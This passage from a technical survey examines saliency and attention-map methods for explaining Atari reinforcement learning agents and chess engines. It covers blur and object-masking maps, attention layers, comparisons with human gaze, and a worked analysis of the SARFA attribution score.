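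### What Greydanus and colleagues concluded about strong agents

The team trained agents that played Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout better than human baselines, then looked for patterns in videos of the agents' saliency maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* lists eight claims that the team made about these agents, none with an accompanying experiment.

In Pong, the agent whose map stayed almost entirely on its own paddle often won with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent couldn't return. Watching without a map, Greydanus and colleagues thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. After seeing the map, they came to believe that the agent had memorized a series of actions and overfitted to this opponent. The map centred on the ball after the shot.

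That the agent memorized a routine is only an interpretation. The saliency on the ball after the shot doesn't show whether the agent did this or stored the ball's path in its LSTM. Saliency there makes sense for the critic, which can predict the point, but by then no move by the agent can change the result.

Greydanus and colleagues' separate memory test can't settle the question either. The numbers in the LSTM's memory have no positions on the screen, so they can't be blurred. The test shrinks them all together, which gives one score per frame but doesn't show what the memory contains. In Space Invaders, these scores showed no clear pattern.

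Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) examined the contents of agents' memory in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They trained small networks to compress an agent's memory, and its features of each frame, into codes made up of −1, 0 and +1. They then inserted these networks into the agent, recorded which code followed which, and merged any that behaved identically. This reduced one perfect Pong policy to 3 memory states and 10 observations. An agent that ignored the screen would need only one observation, so this one was responding to the screen. The earlier Pong agent may have learned a different policy, and in some other games the researchers found agents that made no meaningful use of their observations.

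Later studies support the claim that Pong agents overfit to their opponent. According to *Does DQN really learn?* (2022), a standard DQN also perfects a kill shot after a few million training steps. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a DQN whose maps mark the ball and both paddles, as if the agent were aiming past the opponent. When the opponent is hidden, the same agent can't return the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain that agents learn to estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball up and down. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important but didn't show how the agent used it, and most viewers would have guessed wrong.

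From watching the agent play Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was picking out individual aliens or firing at dense groups. In the videos, the actor's map marked a particular alien, the agent then shot at it, and the critic's map marked the same alien before the reward arrived. They call this a "sophisticated aiming strategy", but admit that the first stage is somewhat hard to see because the critic's map is still marking an alien that the agent has just destroyed. If the agent does aim this way, the marked alien should be the next one hit more often than its neighbours are, but they didn't check this.

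Strong Breakout agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected saliency maps to mark likely tunnel sites from early in the game. In their example, the critic's map was fairly inactive at first, but 20 frames later it marked the far left of the wall and continued to do so for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

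Squaring may make the change look more sudden than it was. If the blur's effect on the value triples from 0.1 to 0.3, the score grows ninefold, from 0.005 to 0.045. The map is also computed from the critic, so it shows what affects the reward the agent expects, not where the agent intends to send the ball. The xaitk-saliency example uses the same trained agent, again finds that holes in the wall strongly affect the value, and infers that the agent has learned to make them. That reproduces the map but adds no independent evidence for the inference. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* reports that when the bricks were moved, the highlighted areas didn't simply follow the tunnel.

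Greydanus and colleagues also studied how saliency maps change during training. They compared copies of each agent saved 10 million training frames apart, using frames from games played by fully trained agents. In Breakout, the maps of both actor and critic were diffuse at first and narrowed later. In Space Invaders, the maps of half-trained agents centred on the shield in front of the agent's ship, while those of fully trained agents centred on targets, including the valuable ship at the top of the screen. The team concluded that the half-trained agents were "spraying bullets" without aiming, which they could have tested without maps by counting the agents' hits.

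In Pong, saliency shifted slightly towards the ball during training, which fits poorly with the idea that the trained agent hardly needs to see the ball.

### Agents that played badly

Greydanus and colleagues used the saliency maps to investigate why the same training method never reached human baselines in Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite or Enduro.

| Game | Marked on the map | Not marked, though it should matter | Their interpretation |
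|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Corridors | Ghosts and Pac-Man | Corridors cleared of dots stand in for Pac-Man's position |
| Frostbite | The goal at the top of the screen | The platform the agent should jump to | The goal is a distraction |
| Enduro | The distant mountains | The car to be avoided | The mountains help with steering |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the saliency map led the researchers to check the rewards. They found that the agent gets zero when a ghost catches it, so it isn't directly penalized for being caught. (It does lose the dots it would have eaten later, but that is a much weaker signal.) This was a useful discovery, but they don't report adding a penalty and retraining the agent, which would have been an easy follow-up. Without that test, the missing penalty and too little training are both possible causes of the poor play.

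The Enduro interpretation has the least support. Blurring greatly changes the long, sharp edge between the mountains and the sky, and the actor's score also counts shifts common to all actions. The saliency map could therefore mark the mountains even if they don't influence the steering.

### The hint-pixel experiment

Nobody knew beforehand what a correct saliency map would look like for any of these agents, so Greydanus and colleagues built agents for which they did know. They used a strong agent as an expert and added a row of "hint" pixels to the top of every frame, with one position lit to indicate the expert's most probable action. They then trained new networks to predict the expert's policy from these frames, which the networks could do from the hint alone. They trained control networks the same way but with random hint pixels, so these networks had to learn from the game itself.

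The team stopped training after 3 million frames, when every agent's average score was at or above the human baseline. They couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. In all three games, however, the saliency maps marked the hint pixels for the overfit agents and concentrated on the game for the control agents.

This test is much stronger evidence than the stories about aiming and tunnelling, because it could have shown that the method fails. The control agents matter as much as the overfit ones because their frames also had hint pixels. If the method marked anything small and bright, it would have highlighted those pixels in the control agents' maps too.

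The test was an easy one, however. The hint is small, never moves, stands apart from everything else and carries the whole answer, so one blurred patch can destroy it. A tunnel is spread over many bricks, and it matters only in combination with the ball and the paddle. The agents also learned by copying an expert and not from rewards, and the team compared the maps by eye. Even here the maps weren't perfectly clean: in some frames an overfit Breakout agent's map marked the ball as well as the hint. What the experiment supports is the claim that a marked region affects the output. It gives no support to claims about how the agent uses that region, and most of the Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout conclusions are of that kind. (The team also showed two of these agents to 31 students, to see whether the maps helped them spot the overfit one.)

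### Masking whole objects

Iyer and colleagues considered pixels the wrong unit for an explanation, since people think about Ms. Pac-Man in terms of ghosts and pellets. Their method first has to find the objects, which it does by template matching. Someone makes a small picture, or template, of each kind of object, and a program slides it across the screen and measures the similarity at every position. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which presents the same method in more detail, use the normalized correlation coefficient:

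R = Σ T·P / √(Σ T² × Σ P²)

T is the template and P is the patch of screen beneath it, each with its average brightness subtracted. The sums run over their pixels. A perfect match gives R = 1, and an unrelated patch gives a value near 0.

Li and colleagues checked the detector on 100 hand-labelled frames from each of five games. Everything it detected was really there, but it missed 4% of the objects in Freeway and Bank Heist, 6% in Space Invaders, 8% in Ms. Pac-Man and 12% in River Raid. A missed object gets no score, so on the map it looks the same as an object that makes no difference to the agent.

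The program then paints over each detected object with the background colour, giving a new state s_o, and records the change in the Q-value of the chosen action:

w = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a)

Suppose the agent moves right with a Q-value of 10. If masking a pellet lowers the Q-value to 9, then w = +1, and Iyer and colleagues call the pellet a "good" object. If masking a ghost raises the Q-value from 10 to 12, then w = −2, and the ghost is "bad". Iyer and colleagues count two runs of the network per object, but the unmasked run is the same for every object, so k objects need only k + 1 runs. Ten objects need 11 runs, compared with 257 for the blur method.

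Keeping the sign is an improvement over the blur method, which squares its scores. For example, a signed map of Seaquest could have helped test Zahavy and colleagues' claim that their agent mistook divers for enemies.

The sign of an object's score doesn't explain why the agent chose an action, however. Suppose a ghost stands to the left of Pac-Man, Q(s,left) is 4 and Q(s,right) is 10. Masking the ghost raises Q(s,left) to 11 and leaves Q(s,right) at 10. The agent goes right only because of the ghost, yet the ghost's score is 0 because the map measures only changes in Q(s,right). The map can also highlight an object that doesn't affect the choice because it shifts all the Q-values equally, like the opponent's paddle in the invented Pong example.

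Li and colleagues used the maps to compare two Ms. Pac-Man agents on 1,000 states from a human's game. One was a double DQN, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating Q-values. The other was the same agent with extra input layers recording where each type of object was. The two agents chose the same move in 98% of the states, so Li and colleagues looked at the roughly 20 states where they differed.

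In one of these, Pac-Man was just to the right of a ghost. The plain agent moved left, towards the ghost, and its map marked a pellet on the left but not the ghost. The other agent moved right, and its map marked the ghost. Li and colleagues concluded that the plain agent had failed to notice the ghost. Their evidence is better than for most such claims. A ghost on the left should lower the agent's estimate for moving left, but removing it apparently made little difference. The method probably didn't fail to detect the ghost, because the other agent's map of the same screen marked it.

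A second example is weaker. With Pac-Man in the upper right corner, the agent with object layers moved right, through an exit that leads to the left side of the maze, and its saliency map marked pellets at the left margin. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the agent had learned how the exit works. But pellets anywhere might raise the expected score, so the marks alone don't show that it had. Iyer and colleagues tested whether people could use such maps in a study with 40 participants.

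### What blurring and masking leave behind or add

Greydanus and colleagues describe the blur as adding uncertainty about where things are, but its effect depends on the size of the object. On a plain background, a bright square of 2 × 2 pixels keeps only about 7% of its contrast at the centre of the blur, so a small ball almost disappears. A 20 × 20 square keeps more than 99% at its centre. Blurring the middle of a large, even area therefore changes almost nothing, so the middle scores near zero however much the network relies on the area, and only the edges can show up on the map.

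A mask removes large and small objects equally well, provided the detector finds them and the background is a single colour. If the background is patterned, the mask leaves a patch with new edges. Li and colleagues' agents receive four frames at a time, so unless the mask covers the object in all four, the network still receives the object's earlier positions. For the agents with extra input layers, the object must be removed from its layer as well as from the picture.

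Removing an object can also turn one game situation into another. A Breakout screen with no ball is normal, since it appears before each launch. If masking the ball changes an agent's output, the network may be responding as it would between balls, rather than reacting to the loss of information about the ball's position. Masking a brick has a similar effect, since a successful hit also removes a brick. Other masks create situations that never occur. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Pong without a paddle.

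Puri and colleagues also point out that a method can't show that an empty space matters if it only removes things. An open corridor in Ms. Pac-Man may be the reason for a move, but it contains nothing to mask. Blurring can show that a gap in the Breakout wall matters, but only because it smears the neighbouring bricks into the gap.

Changing one thing at a time also causes a problem when objects can replace each other. If two pellets are equally close and the agent needs only one, removing either leaves the Q-value unchanged. Both pellets then score zero, although removing them together would change the agent's decision.

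The colour of the mask affects the result. Huber and colleagues made saliency maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent by covering small squares of the screen, once in black and once in grey. To test a map, they hid the whole screen, uncovered the pixels in order of their scores, and rated the map higher the faster the Q-value recovered.

| Map | Screen hidden in black | Screen hidden by random noise |
|---|---|---|
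| Made with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Made with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each map did well on one test but worse than random scores on the other. Huber and colleagues concluded that a perturbation map shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of change, so researchers have to decide which changes are meaningful in the game before they make the map.

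## Agents with attention layers, and comparisons with human gaze

Researchers can get a saliency map from an attention layer without altering the screen or running a backward pass. The layer multiplies the features at each screen location by a weight as the agent computes its move, and they draw these weights over the frame. This takes almost no extra computation, but the layer has to be part of the agent during training, so researchers can't use it to explain an agent that was trained without one.

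### From features to weights to a move

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, describe an agent that chooses its moves in five steps.

1. Convolutional and recurrent layers turn the frame into a grid of 27 × 20 locations. Each location i has two lists of numbers, a key k_i and a content vector v_i.
2. An LSTM, the agent's memory, produces a query q, a list as long as a key.
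3. The layer compares the query with every key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1: α_i = exp(q·k_i) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j).
4. It adds up the content vectors in proportion to the weights: answer = Σ_i α_i v_i.
5. The answer goes to the LSTM, which outputs the policy and V(s).

With only three locations and q·k values of 3, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the answer would consist mostly of the first location's content.

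The sum in step 4 discards position, because swapping two locations wouldn't change it. Mott and colleagues therefore append 64 numbers that encode position to every key and content vector. A query can then match a kind of object wherever it is, a fixed place on the screen, or a mixture of the two. The agent makes four queries per frame, and each produces one map.

The queries are "top-down" because they come from the agent's memory and not from the current frame. To test whether this matters, Mott and colleagues trained two other versions on seven games, one with fixed queries and one that weighted each location by the size of its key. Scores are human-normalized, with 0% for random play and 100% for a human player. The median was 541% with top-down queries and about 275% for each of the other versions. The three versions did not differ on Enduro, and on Seaquest the fixed queries scored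 1,436% while the top-down queries scored 28%. The top-down design had scored 547% on Seaquest in the main comparison, so results for a single game can vary widely.

### Where the layer sits and what it costs in score

Over 57 games, Mott and colleagues' agent had a median score of 407%, compared with 285% for a deeper network without attention or memory. In some games, though, the attention agent scored far lower than the other network, such as Chopper Command (12% versus 5,885%) and Battle Zone (2% versus 152%).

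*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) added a smaller "region-sensitive" module to Rainbow, an improved DQN, between the last convolutional layer and the layers that compute Q-values. The module produces two sets of weights over the 7 × 7 grid, multiplies the features by each set and adds the two results. It doesn't sum over locations, so the grid stays intact and needs no position codes. The new agent beat the paper's own run of Rainbow in seven of eight games and tied in Pong. The largest gain, from 3,001 to 19,670 points in Space Invaders, is misleading because that run of Rainbow did unusually badly there. Rainbow's published score is 18,789, only about 5% lower than the new agent's.

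Nikulin and colleagues put their module in the same place but left its weights unnormalized, so they don't have to add up to 1. They tested it with two sets of convolutional layers. The Sparse version keeps the standard DQN layers. In the Dense version, each location covers a smaller patch of the screen, which makes the maps sharper, but the finer grid takes so much memory that the network has to sum over locations. They trained both versions with PPO, alongside an agent without attention and one with Yang and colleagues' module. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

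| Game | No attention | Sparse | Dense | Region-sensitive module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 | 583 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 | 605 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 | 3,851 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 | 3,943 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 | 1,670 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 | 2,562 |

The Sparse version does not lower scores, though its lead in Space Invaders is unreliable because the standard deviation there is 13,230. The Dense version usually lowers scores a lot. Much of that loss probably comes from the summing, because adding the same sum to the Sparse version cut its BeamRider score to 3,356 and its Enduro score to 1,917. Yang and colleagues' module, which had helped Rainbow, lowered the PPO agent's average in five of the six games, so its benefit seems to depend on the training method.

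In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2018) use attention differently, to calculate Q-values from stored returns. Their agent stores 20 keys for each action, and each key has a fixed return between −25 and 25. The agent weights these returns by comparing its summary of the whole screen with the keys, and the weighted average is the action's Q-value. The weights account for the Q-value exactly and show which returns the agent expects, but not which parts of the screen led it to expect them. After 10 million frames, the agent outscored a double DQN in all eight games tested, including Ms. Pac-Man (6,132 to 2,251). It also explored differently during training, so the higher scores may not be due to attention.

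### What the maps seemed to show

In Space Invaders, Mott and colleagues saw a spot of high attention weight on each side of the agent's ship. When a bullet crossed one of the spots, the ship moved the other way. They call these spots "trip-wires" and describe similar ones in Breakout. A method that only removes objects couldn't have found them, because a trip-wire is usually a patch of empty screen.

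In Ms. Pac-Man, the attention weights were high along the corridors ahead of the player, which Mott and colleagues interpret as scanning possible paths for ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues, by contrast, had interpreted highlighted corridors in their weak Ms. Pac-Man agent's maps as a stand-in for Pac-Man's position. The agents may have differed, or researchers may tend to see planning in the maps of strong agents and confusion in the maps of weak ones.

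Yang and colleagues offer the most elaborate interpretations. In Enduro the player has to pass a certain number of cars each day, and a counter shows how many remain. With about 13 to go, one of the two maps moved from the road to the counter, and they describe the agent as "counting down". Once the agent had passed enough cars, both maps marked the flags that replace the counter, and it stopped driving. Shortly before the next day began it accelerated, while one map marked the mountains and sky, which they interpret as the agent recognizing dawn. These interpretations are plausible and would be easy to test by changing the counter or recolouring the sky, but they report no such test.

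In Seaquest, Nikulin and colleagues' saliency maps highlighted the oxygen bar as oxygen ran low, and the submarine then surfaced. In Breakout, the Sparse agent's attention weights stayed on the upper part of the screen after the agent had knocked out bricks there. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that this agent hasn't learned a general concept of a tunnel and just aims wherever it has hit before.

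Annasamy and Sycara did test their interpretation. They trained their agent to reconstruct the screen from its internal summary, then used the same decoder to turn the stored keys into pictures. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures showed yellow blobs at many positions, as if the agent had memorized where Pac-Man stood when a given move brought a reward. They therefore added a pellet right beside a route the agent had taken in training. The agent ignored it and repeated the old route. In Space Invaders, they turned the usual triangle of ships upside down, and the agent went on shooting from the left and failed to clear them. These are a few hand-made cases, but they support memorization much better than the pictures alone.

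### Are the maps faithful by construction?

Attention maps are appealing as explanations because the agent uses the attention weights to compute its move. Mott and colleagues argue that this gives more assurance than other saliency methods that the marked regions cause the agent's actions. The argument has two gaps, since a weight may not correspond exactly to the screen region it marks, and a region with a large weight may have little effect on the action.

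The first gap arises because the weights apply to features, not pixels. In the standard DQN layers, each location on the 7 × 7 grid receives information from 36 × 36 pixels, or 18% of the 84 × 84 screen. On the enlarged map, the same location covers only 12 × 12 pixels. A ball well outside the bright square may therefore be the reason for the square's weight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such overlays are highly inaccurate. They instead take the location with the largest attention score and mark every pixel that affects that score. This shows the full area that might matter, but it explains the attention score rather than the Q-value.

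Mott and colleagues' layers also combine 36 × 36 pixels of the current frame at each location, although the map shows each location as 8 × 8 pixels. Their recurrent layer passes information between neighbouring locations at every step, so a location can hold traces of things that were elsewhere on the screen several frames earlier.

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, point out that the marks for the enemies in Mott and colleagues' Space Invaders maps are shifted to the upper left in one map and to the lower left in another. Pham and Cangelosi's agent divides the screen into patches that don't overlap and computes one weight per patch before applying ordinary convolutional layers, so each weight belongs to a definite patch. Over 57 games, the two averages they report (157% and 944%) are slightly higher than those of the same agent without attention (140% and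 922%).

Pham and Cangelosi judged the clarity of the maps by eye and found them clear in every game, whatever the agent's score. The maps still marked objects when an agent trained on Krull played Hero, or the reverse. They take this as a sign of reliability, but it could equally mean that the layer marks anything that stands out, since an agent is unlikely to have learned which objects matter in a game it has never played.

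The second gap remains even when the map is perfectly aligned with the screen. Suppose one location has a weight of 0.9 and the content 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and the content 5. The weighted sum is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, all of it from the location that looks dark on the map. Later layers may also ignore what a bright location contributes, or use it in a way that raises every action's score equally. Nikulin and colleagues note that if their module's own parameters are all zero, it outputs the constant ln 2 ≈ 0.69 everywhere. The later layers could compensate for that constant, and nothing in the training requires the map to be informative, so the agent could in principle play as well as one without attention while its map stayed blank.

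Mott and colleagues ran three checks relevant to this gap. In the first, they set every attention weight below 10% of the largest to zero and let the agent keep playing. Its scores were 88% of normal in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. The agent can therefore play without most of the dark areas, though possibly with a moderate loss in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man. The check doesn't show that the bright areas determine the action.

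For the second check, they pasted an extra fish into the picture in Seaquest, at a time and place where none appears in training. The weights moved to the fish, and the agent approached and fired. The fish existed only in the picture and couldn't be destroyed, so the agent turned back and fired again. In the one sequence they present, this shows that the fish influenced both the map and the action, but not that the action depended on the weights.

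The third check compared the weights with blur-based maps of the same agent. Mott and colleagues measured changes in the action probabilities instead of the logits, which avoids counting shifts common to all actions. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the policy was most sensitive to the area marked by one of the four sets of weights, and the value estimate to the area marked by another. This is the most direct evidence that the weights affect the outputs. It also means that finding out which output a single set of weights affects requires a second method.

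Transformers, which stack several attention layers, widen both gaps. After the first layer, each location mixes information from the whole screen, so a weight in a later layer does not correspond to a clear place on the screen. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes an agent with a four-layer transformer on top of convolutional features, and examines it with Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation.

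### Recording where people look

Since nobody knows what a correct saliency map for an agent looks like, several researchers have used human gaze as a standard. Most use the *Atari-HEAD* recordings (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019). Four amateurs played 20 Atari games for a total of 117 hours while an eye tracker took 1,000 readings per second, giving 328 million usable gaze samples. The average gaze-tracking error was less than 1% of the screen size.

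The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, and ran at no more than 20 frames per second if the player held a key down. At the normal 60 frames per second, players don't have time to look at everything that matters, and they react about 17 frames late, so the recording would pair each action with the wrong screen. With the pauses, the players matched or beat world records in eight games. Their gaze therefore records careful play, which suits a comparison with agents that also process one frame at a time.

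Nikulin and colleagues compared attention maps with an earlier, 44-hour release of these recordings. One of their measures, normalized scanpath saliency, rescales a map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked, so the score expected by chance is 0. The Sparse agent scored from 0.51 in Breakout to 1.66 in Space Invaders. The Dense agent scored 1.39 in Breakout but fell below chance in Ms. Pac-Man (−0.14) and Space Invaders (−0.23). No design was best across the five games.

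Another measure, shuffled AUC, tests whether a map distinguishes where people looked in a given frame from where they looked in other frames of the same game. A score of 0.5 is chance level. In Enduro, the Sparse agent had the best scanpath score of any design, 1.59, but a shuffled AUC of only 0.53. Its map apparently marked the part of the screen where Enduro players usually look but hardly followed their gaze from frame to frame.

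More human-like maps weren't associated with better play either. In Breakout, the Sparse agent had the highest game score and the lowest scanpath score of the designs compared.

### Whether agents become more human-like as they learn

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did find a link between performance and similarity to human gaze. They trained PPO agents without attention layers on six games and made blur-based saliency maps at several stages of training. A separate network, trained on the Atari-HEAD recordings, predicted where a person would look in each frame, so they could use frames from the agents' own games, which no person had played.

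The correlation between agent maps and predicted gaze averaged 0.17 before training and 0.32 at the end, so untrained networks already showed more than half of the final agreement. Guo and colleagues explain that these networks respond to visually prominent features, which people also tend to look at. Even 0.32 is modest, since squaring it gives a shared variation of only about 10%.

Agreement with gaze rose along with the game score during training, and the correlation between the two averaged 0.81. This is weak evidence of a link on its own, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate. As a control, Guo and colleagues also compared the agents' maps with a map of motion on the screen. Agreement with motion had a correlation of only 0.40 with the score, so agents learning to follow moving things doesn't fully explain the link with gaze. Agreement with gaze also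 correlated with score across finished agents trained by different algorithms, at 0.63 over five games.

Guo and colleagues then looked at frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's saliency map agreed with human gaze less than usual, and in one example it missed an enemy that a person would have looked at. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, agreement was higher than usual. They conclude that the Montezuma agents failed to pick out the right objects, while the other agents picked them out but chose the wrong move. This distinction helps sort failures for further study, but it assumes that when the map highlights a ghost, the agent recognizes it as a danger.

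A difference between an agent's saliency map and human gaze isn't necessarily a fault. Guo and colleagues varied the discount factor γ and found that the maps were most human-like at 0.9. At 0.9999, the Breakout agent's map centred on the number of lives left, and at 0.99 or above, the Seaquest agent's map highlighted the oxygen bar. People need this information too, but they can remember it after a glance, and an eye tracker doesn't record what they remember or see in their peripheral vision.

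Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover this hidden part from people's moves. They train one network to predict a player's next action and another to choose the few screen features the first may use. Features from a random frame replace the rest. In six games, the method gave sparser maps for people than for agents, and the human maps agreed better with gaze. Agents guided by the human maps learned slightly better than ordinary ones, and clearly better than agents guided by gaze alone. But a feature that helps predict a move isn't always one the player relied on, so these maps are also an imperfect standard.

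If the saliency map is accurate, agreement with human gaze is therefore evidence that an agent depends on objects people find relevant, but not that it uses them as people do. A person playing Pong may track the opponent's paddle to aim past it, while an agent may track it to estimate the ball's height, as Blüml and colleagues found. Researchers can distinguish these uses only by hiding or moving the paddle.

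## Removing pieces to explain a chess or Go move

The chess equivalent of painting over a ghost in an Atari game is to remove a piece and run the engine again. The position already lists every piece, so no object detection is needed. But removing almost any piece changes the value of almost every move.

Puri and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6 (Bb6 in chess notation). The bishop traps Black's queen on c7 and rook on a5, and a white knight on a4 protects it. White's queen, on d1, plays no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of the position and the Q-value of every move, because it is White's strongest piece. Iyer and colleagues' score and Greydanus and colleagues' critic score therefore both mark the queen as important. A black pawn on c6 causes a second problem. Removing it leaves Bb6 as good as before but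 improves a rival move, Bb4, so any score that adds up changes over all moves marks the pawn as important.

### Deriving the SARFA score

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to give a piece a high score when it affects the chosen move in particular (specificity) and a low score when it mainly affects other moves (relevance). The method needs only the engine's Q-value for each move, with and without the piece. Here, s is the original position, s′ is the same position without the piece, and â is the move the engine chose.

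The first step turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax:

P(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b))

A piece that helps all moves equally doesn't affect the shares. Specificity is the drop in the chosen move's share:

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

The second step looks only at the other moves and computes their shares among themselves:

P_rem(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ_{b≠â} exp(Q(s,b))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the removal has changed these shares. It is 0 if they stay the same and grows as they move apart:

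D = Σ_{a≠â} P_rem(s′,a) × ln[P_rem(s′,a) / P_rem(s,a)]

Relevance should be high when D is low, so the third step converts D to a number between 0 and 1:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

Finally, the score is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean can't exceed twice the smaller of its two terms, so a piece needs both a large drop in share and a high K to score well.

### Three removals worked through

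Suppose an engine rates three moves at Q = (2, 1, 0) and plays the first. That move's share is e² / (e² + e + 1) = 0.665. The table shows three possible removals, with Iyer and colleagues' score for comparison.

| Q-values after removal | What the piece was doing | Chosen move's share | K | SARFA score | Drop in chosen Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | Helping every move equally | 0.665 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
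| (0, 1, 0) | Supporting the chosen move | 0.212 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 |
| (2, 1, 3) | Holding back the third move | 0.245 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 |

The first piece behaves like White's queen in the Bb6 position, and SARFA correctly gives it zero. The second behaves like the knight. Removing it lowers the share by 0.453 and leaves the other two moves in the same proportion to each other, so K = 1 and S = 2 × 0.453 / 1.453 = 0.62.

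The method falls short of its aim with the third piece, which behaves like the pawn on c6. Removing it changes the relative shares of the two rival moves from (0.731, 0.269) to (0.119, 0.881), which gives D = 0.83 and K = 0.55. The chosen move's share drops by 0.42 because a rival overtakes it. The piece therefore scores 0.48, although it doesn't support the chosen move. The score would have been 0.59 without the relevance term, so K lowers it by only about a fifth.

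The score rises further if the removal affects the rival more. If the removal raises the third move to 5 instead of 3, the piece scores 0.52. Δp keeps growing as the third move rises, but K can't fall below 0.43, because the move already had a 0.269 share among the rivals and D therefore can't exceed ln(1/0.269) = 1.31.

K also doesn't detect pieces that lower the Q-values of all the rival moves equally. If removing such a piece changes the Q-values to (2, 3, 2), the rivals' relative probabilities stay the same, so K stays at 1 and the score is 0.62, the same as for the piece that supports the chosen move. A softmax gives the same probabilities whether the chosen move loses 2 points or the rivals all gain 2.

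On a web page about *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that removing the pawn lowers the share of Bb6, but they call the pawn irrelevant because the drop comes only from Bb4's gain. Whether they are right depends on whether the map is meant to show why the engine preferred this move to another or what makes this move good. A piece that holds back a rival move belongs on the first kind of map but not the second. SARFA mixes the two. In the earlier Ms. Pac-Man example, it gives 0.84 to the ghost that was the only reason for going right, which scored 0 by Iyer and colleagues' method.

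### Cases the formula leaves open

Removing a piece can make the chosen move more attractive, for instance if the piece was defending against it. If the Q-values go from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 0), the share rises from 0.665 to 0.844. Then Δp is negative and the formula gives −0.43, although Puri and colleagues define the score as lying between 0 and 1. When the rise equals K, the formula divides by zero. Their paper gives no rule for these cases. Setting such scores to zero would keep the map within range, but it would also hide every piece that makes the move less attractive, which Iyer and colleagues' signed score would show as "bad".

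The piece that makes the move is another special case. SARFA compares only moves that are legal both before and after the removal, and Bb6 isn't legal without the bishop, so the formula, taken literally, gives the bishop no score. Puri and colleagues sometimes mark the moving piece in their maps, so they must have handled it separately, but they don't explain how.

Because only shared moves are compared, different pieces are also scored against different sets of moves. Removing a queen excludes all its moves from the comparison, while removing a blocked pawn excludes none. Moves that become possible only when a piece is removed are excluded too.

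The scores also depend on the unit of the Q-values, since the softmax has no setting to adjust for scale. Suppose removing a piece lowers the chosen move's Q-value from 2 pawns to 1.5 and leaves the other two moves at 1 and 0. With Q-values in pawns, the piece scores 0.21. In centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), the Q-values before the removal are 200, 100 and 0, the chosen move's share is practically 1 before and after, and the piece scores 0. If an engine instead rates positions from −1 to +1 and there are 30 legal moves, the best move's share is at most 0.20, so no piece can score above 0.34. Puri and colleagues don't specify a scaling. Scores within one map may still rank the pieces sensibly, but scores from different engines aren't comparable.

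### What the maps showed in chess and Go

Puri and colleagues used Stockfish 10 for most of their chess examples. Its Q-values come from a search, so the maps reflect the lines the engine examined.

In the Bb6 position, SARFA marked the two trapped pieces and the knight, but not White's queen or the pawn. The pawn's absence is consistent with the worked example, because the size of the effect depends on the Q-values of all the moves. Other maps matched well-known tactics. In one position, White sacrifices the queen by taking a pawn on h7. Black's king has to recapture, and a rook then gives checkmate on h5 because a bishop guards g6, the king's escape square. The map marked the queen, rook and bishop.

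Maps of three different moves from the same position are better evidence of specificity. A pawn on g7 stood out on the map for a queen move to d4, which protects the pawn, but not on the maps for the other two moves. A score that measured how much the pawn matters to the position as a whole would have highlighted it on all three maps.

These interpretations are better supported than those of Atari agents, because anyone can check a short tactic by playing it out. If the bishop didn't guard g6, the king could escape. This shows that the bishop matters in the position, but Stockfish's calculation could in principle rely on something else as well. An engine that finds the checkmate by search plausibly relies on the pieces that matter in the position, but this is less certain for a neural network choosing a move in a quiet position.

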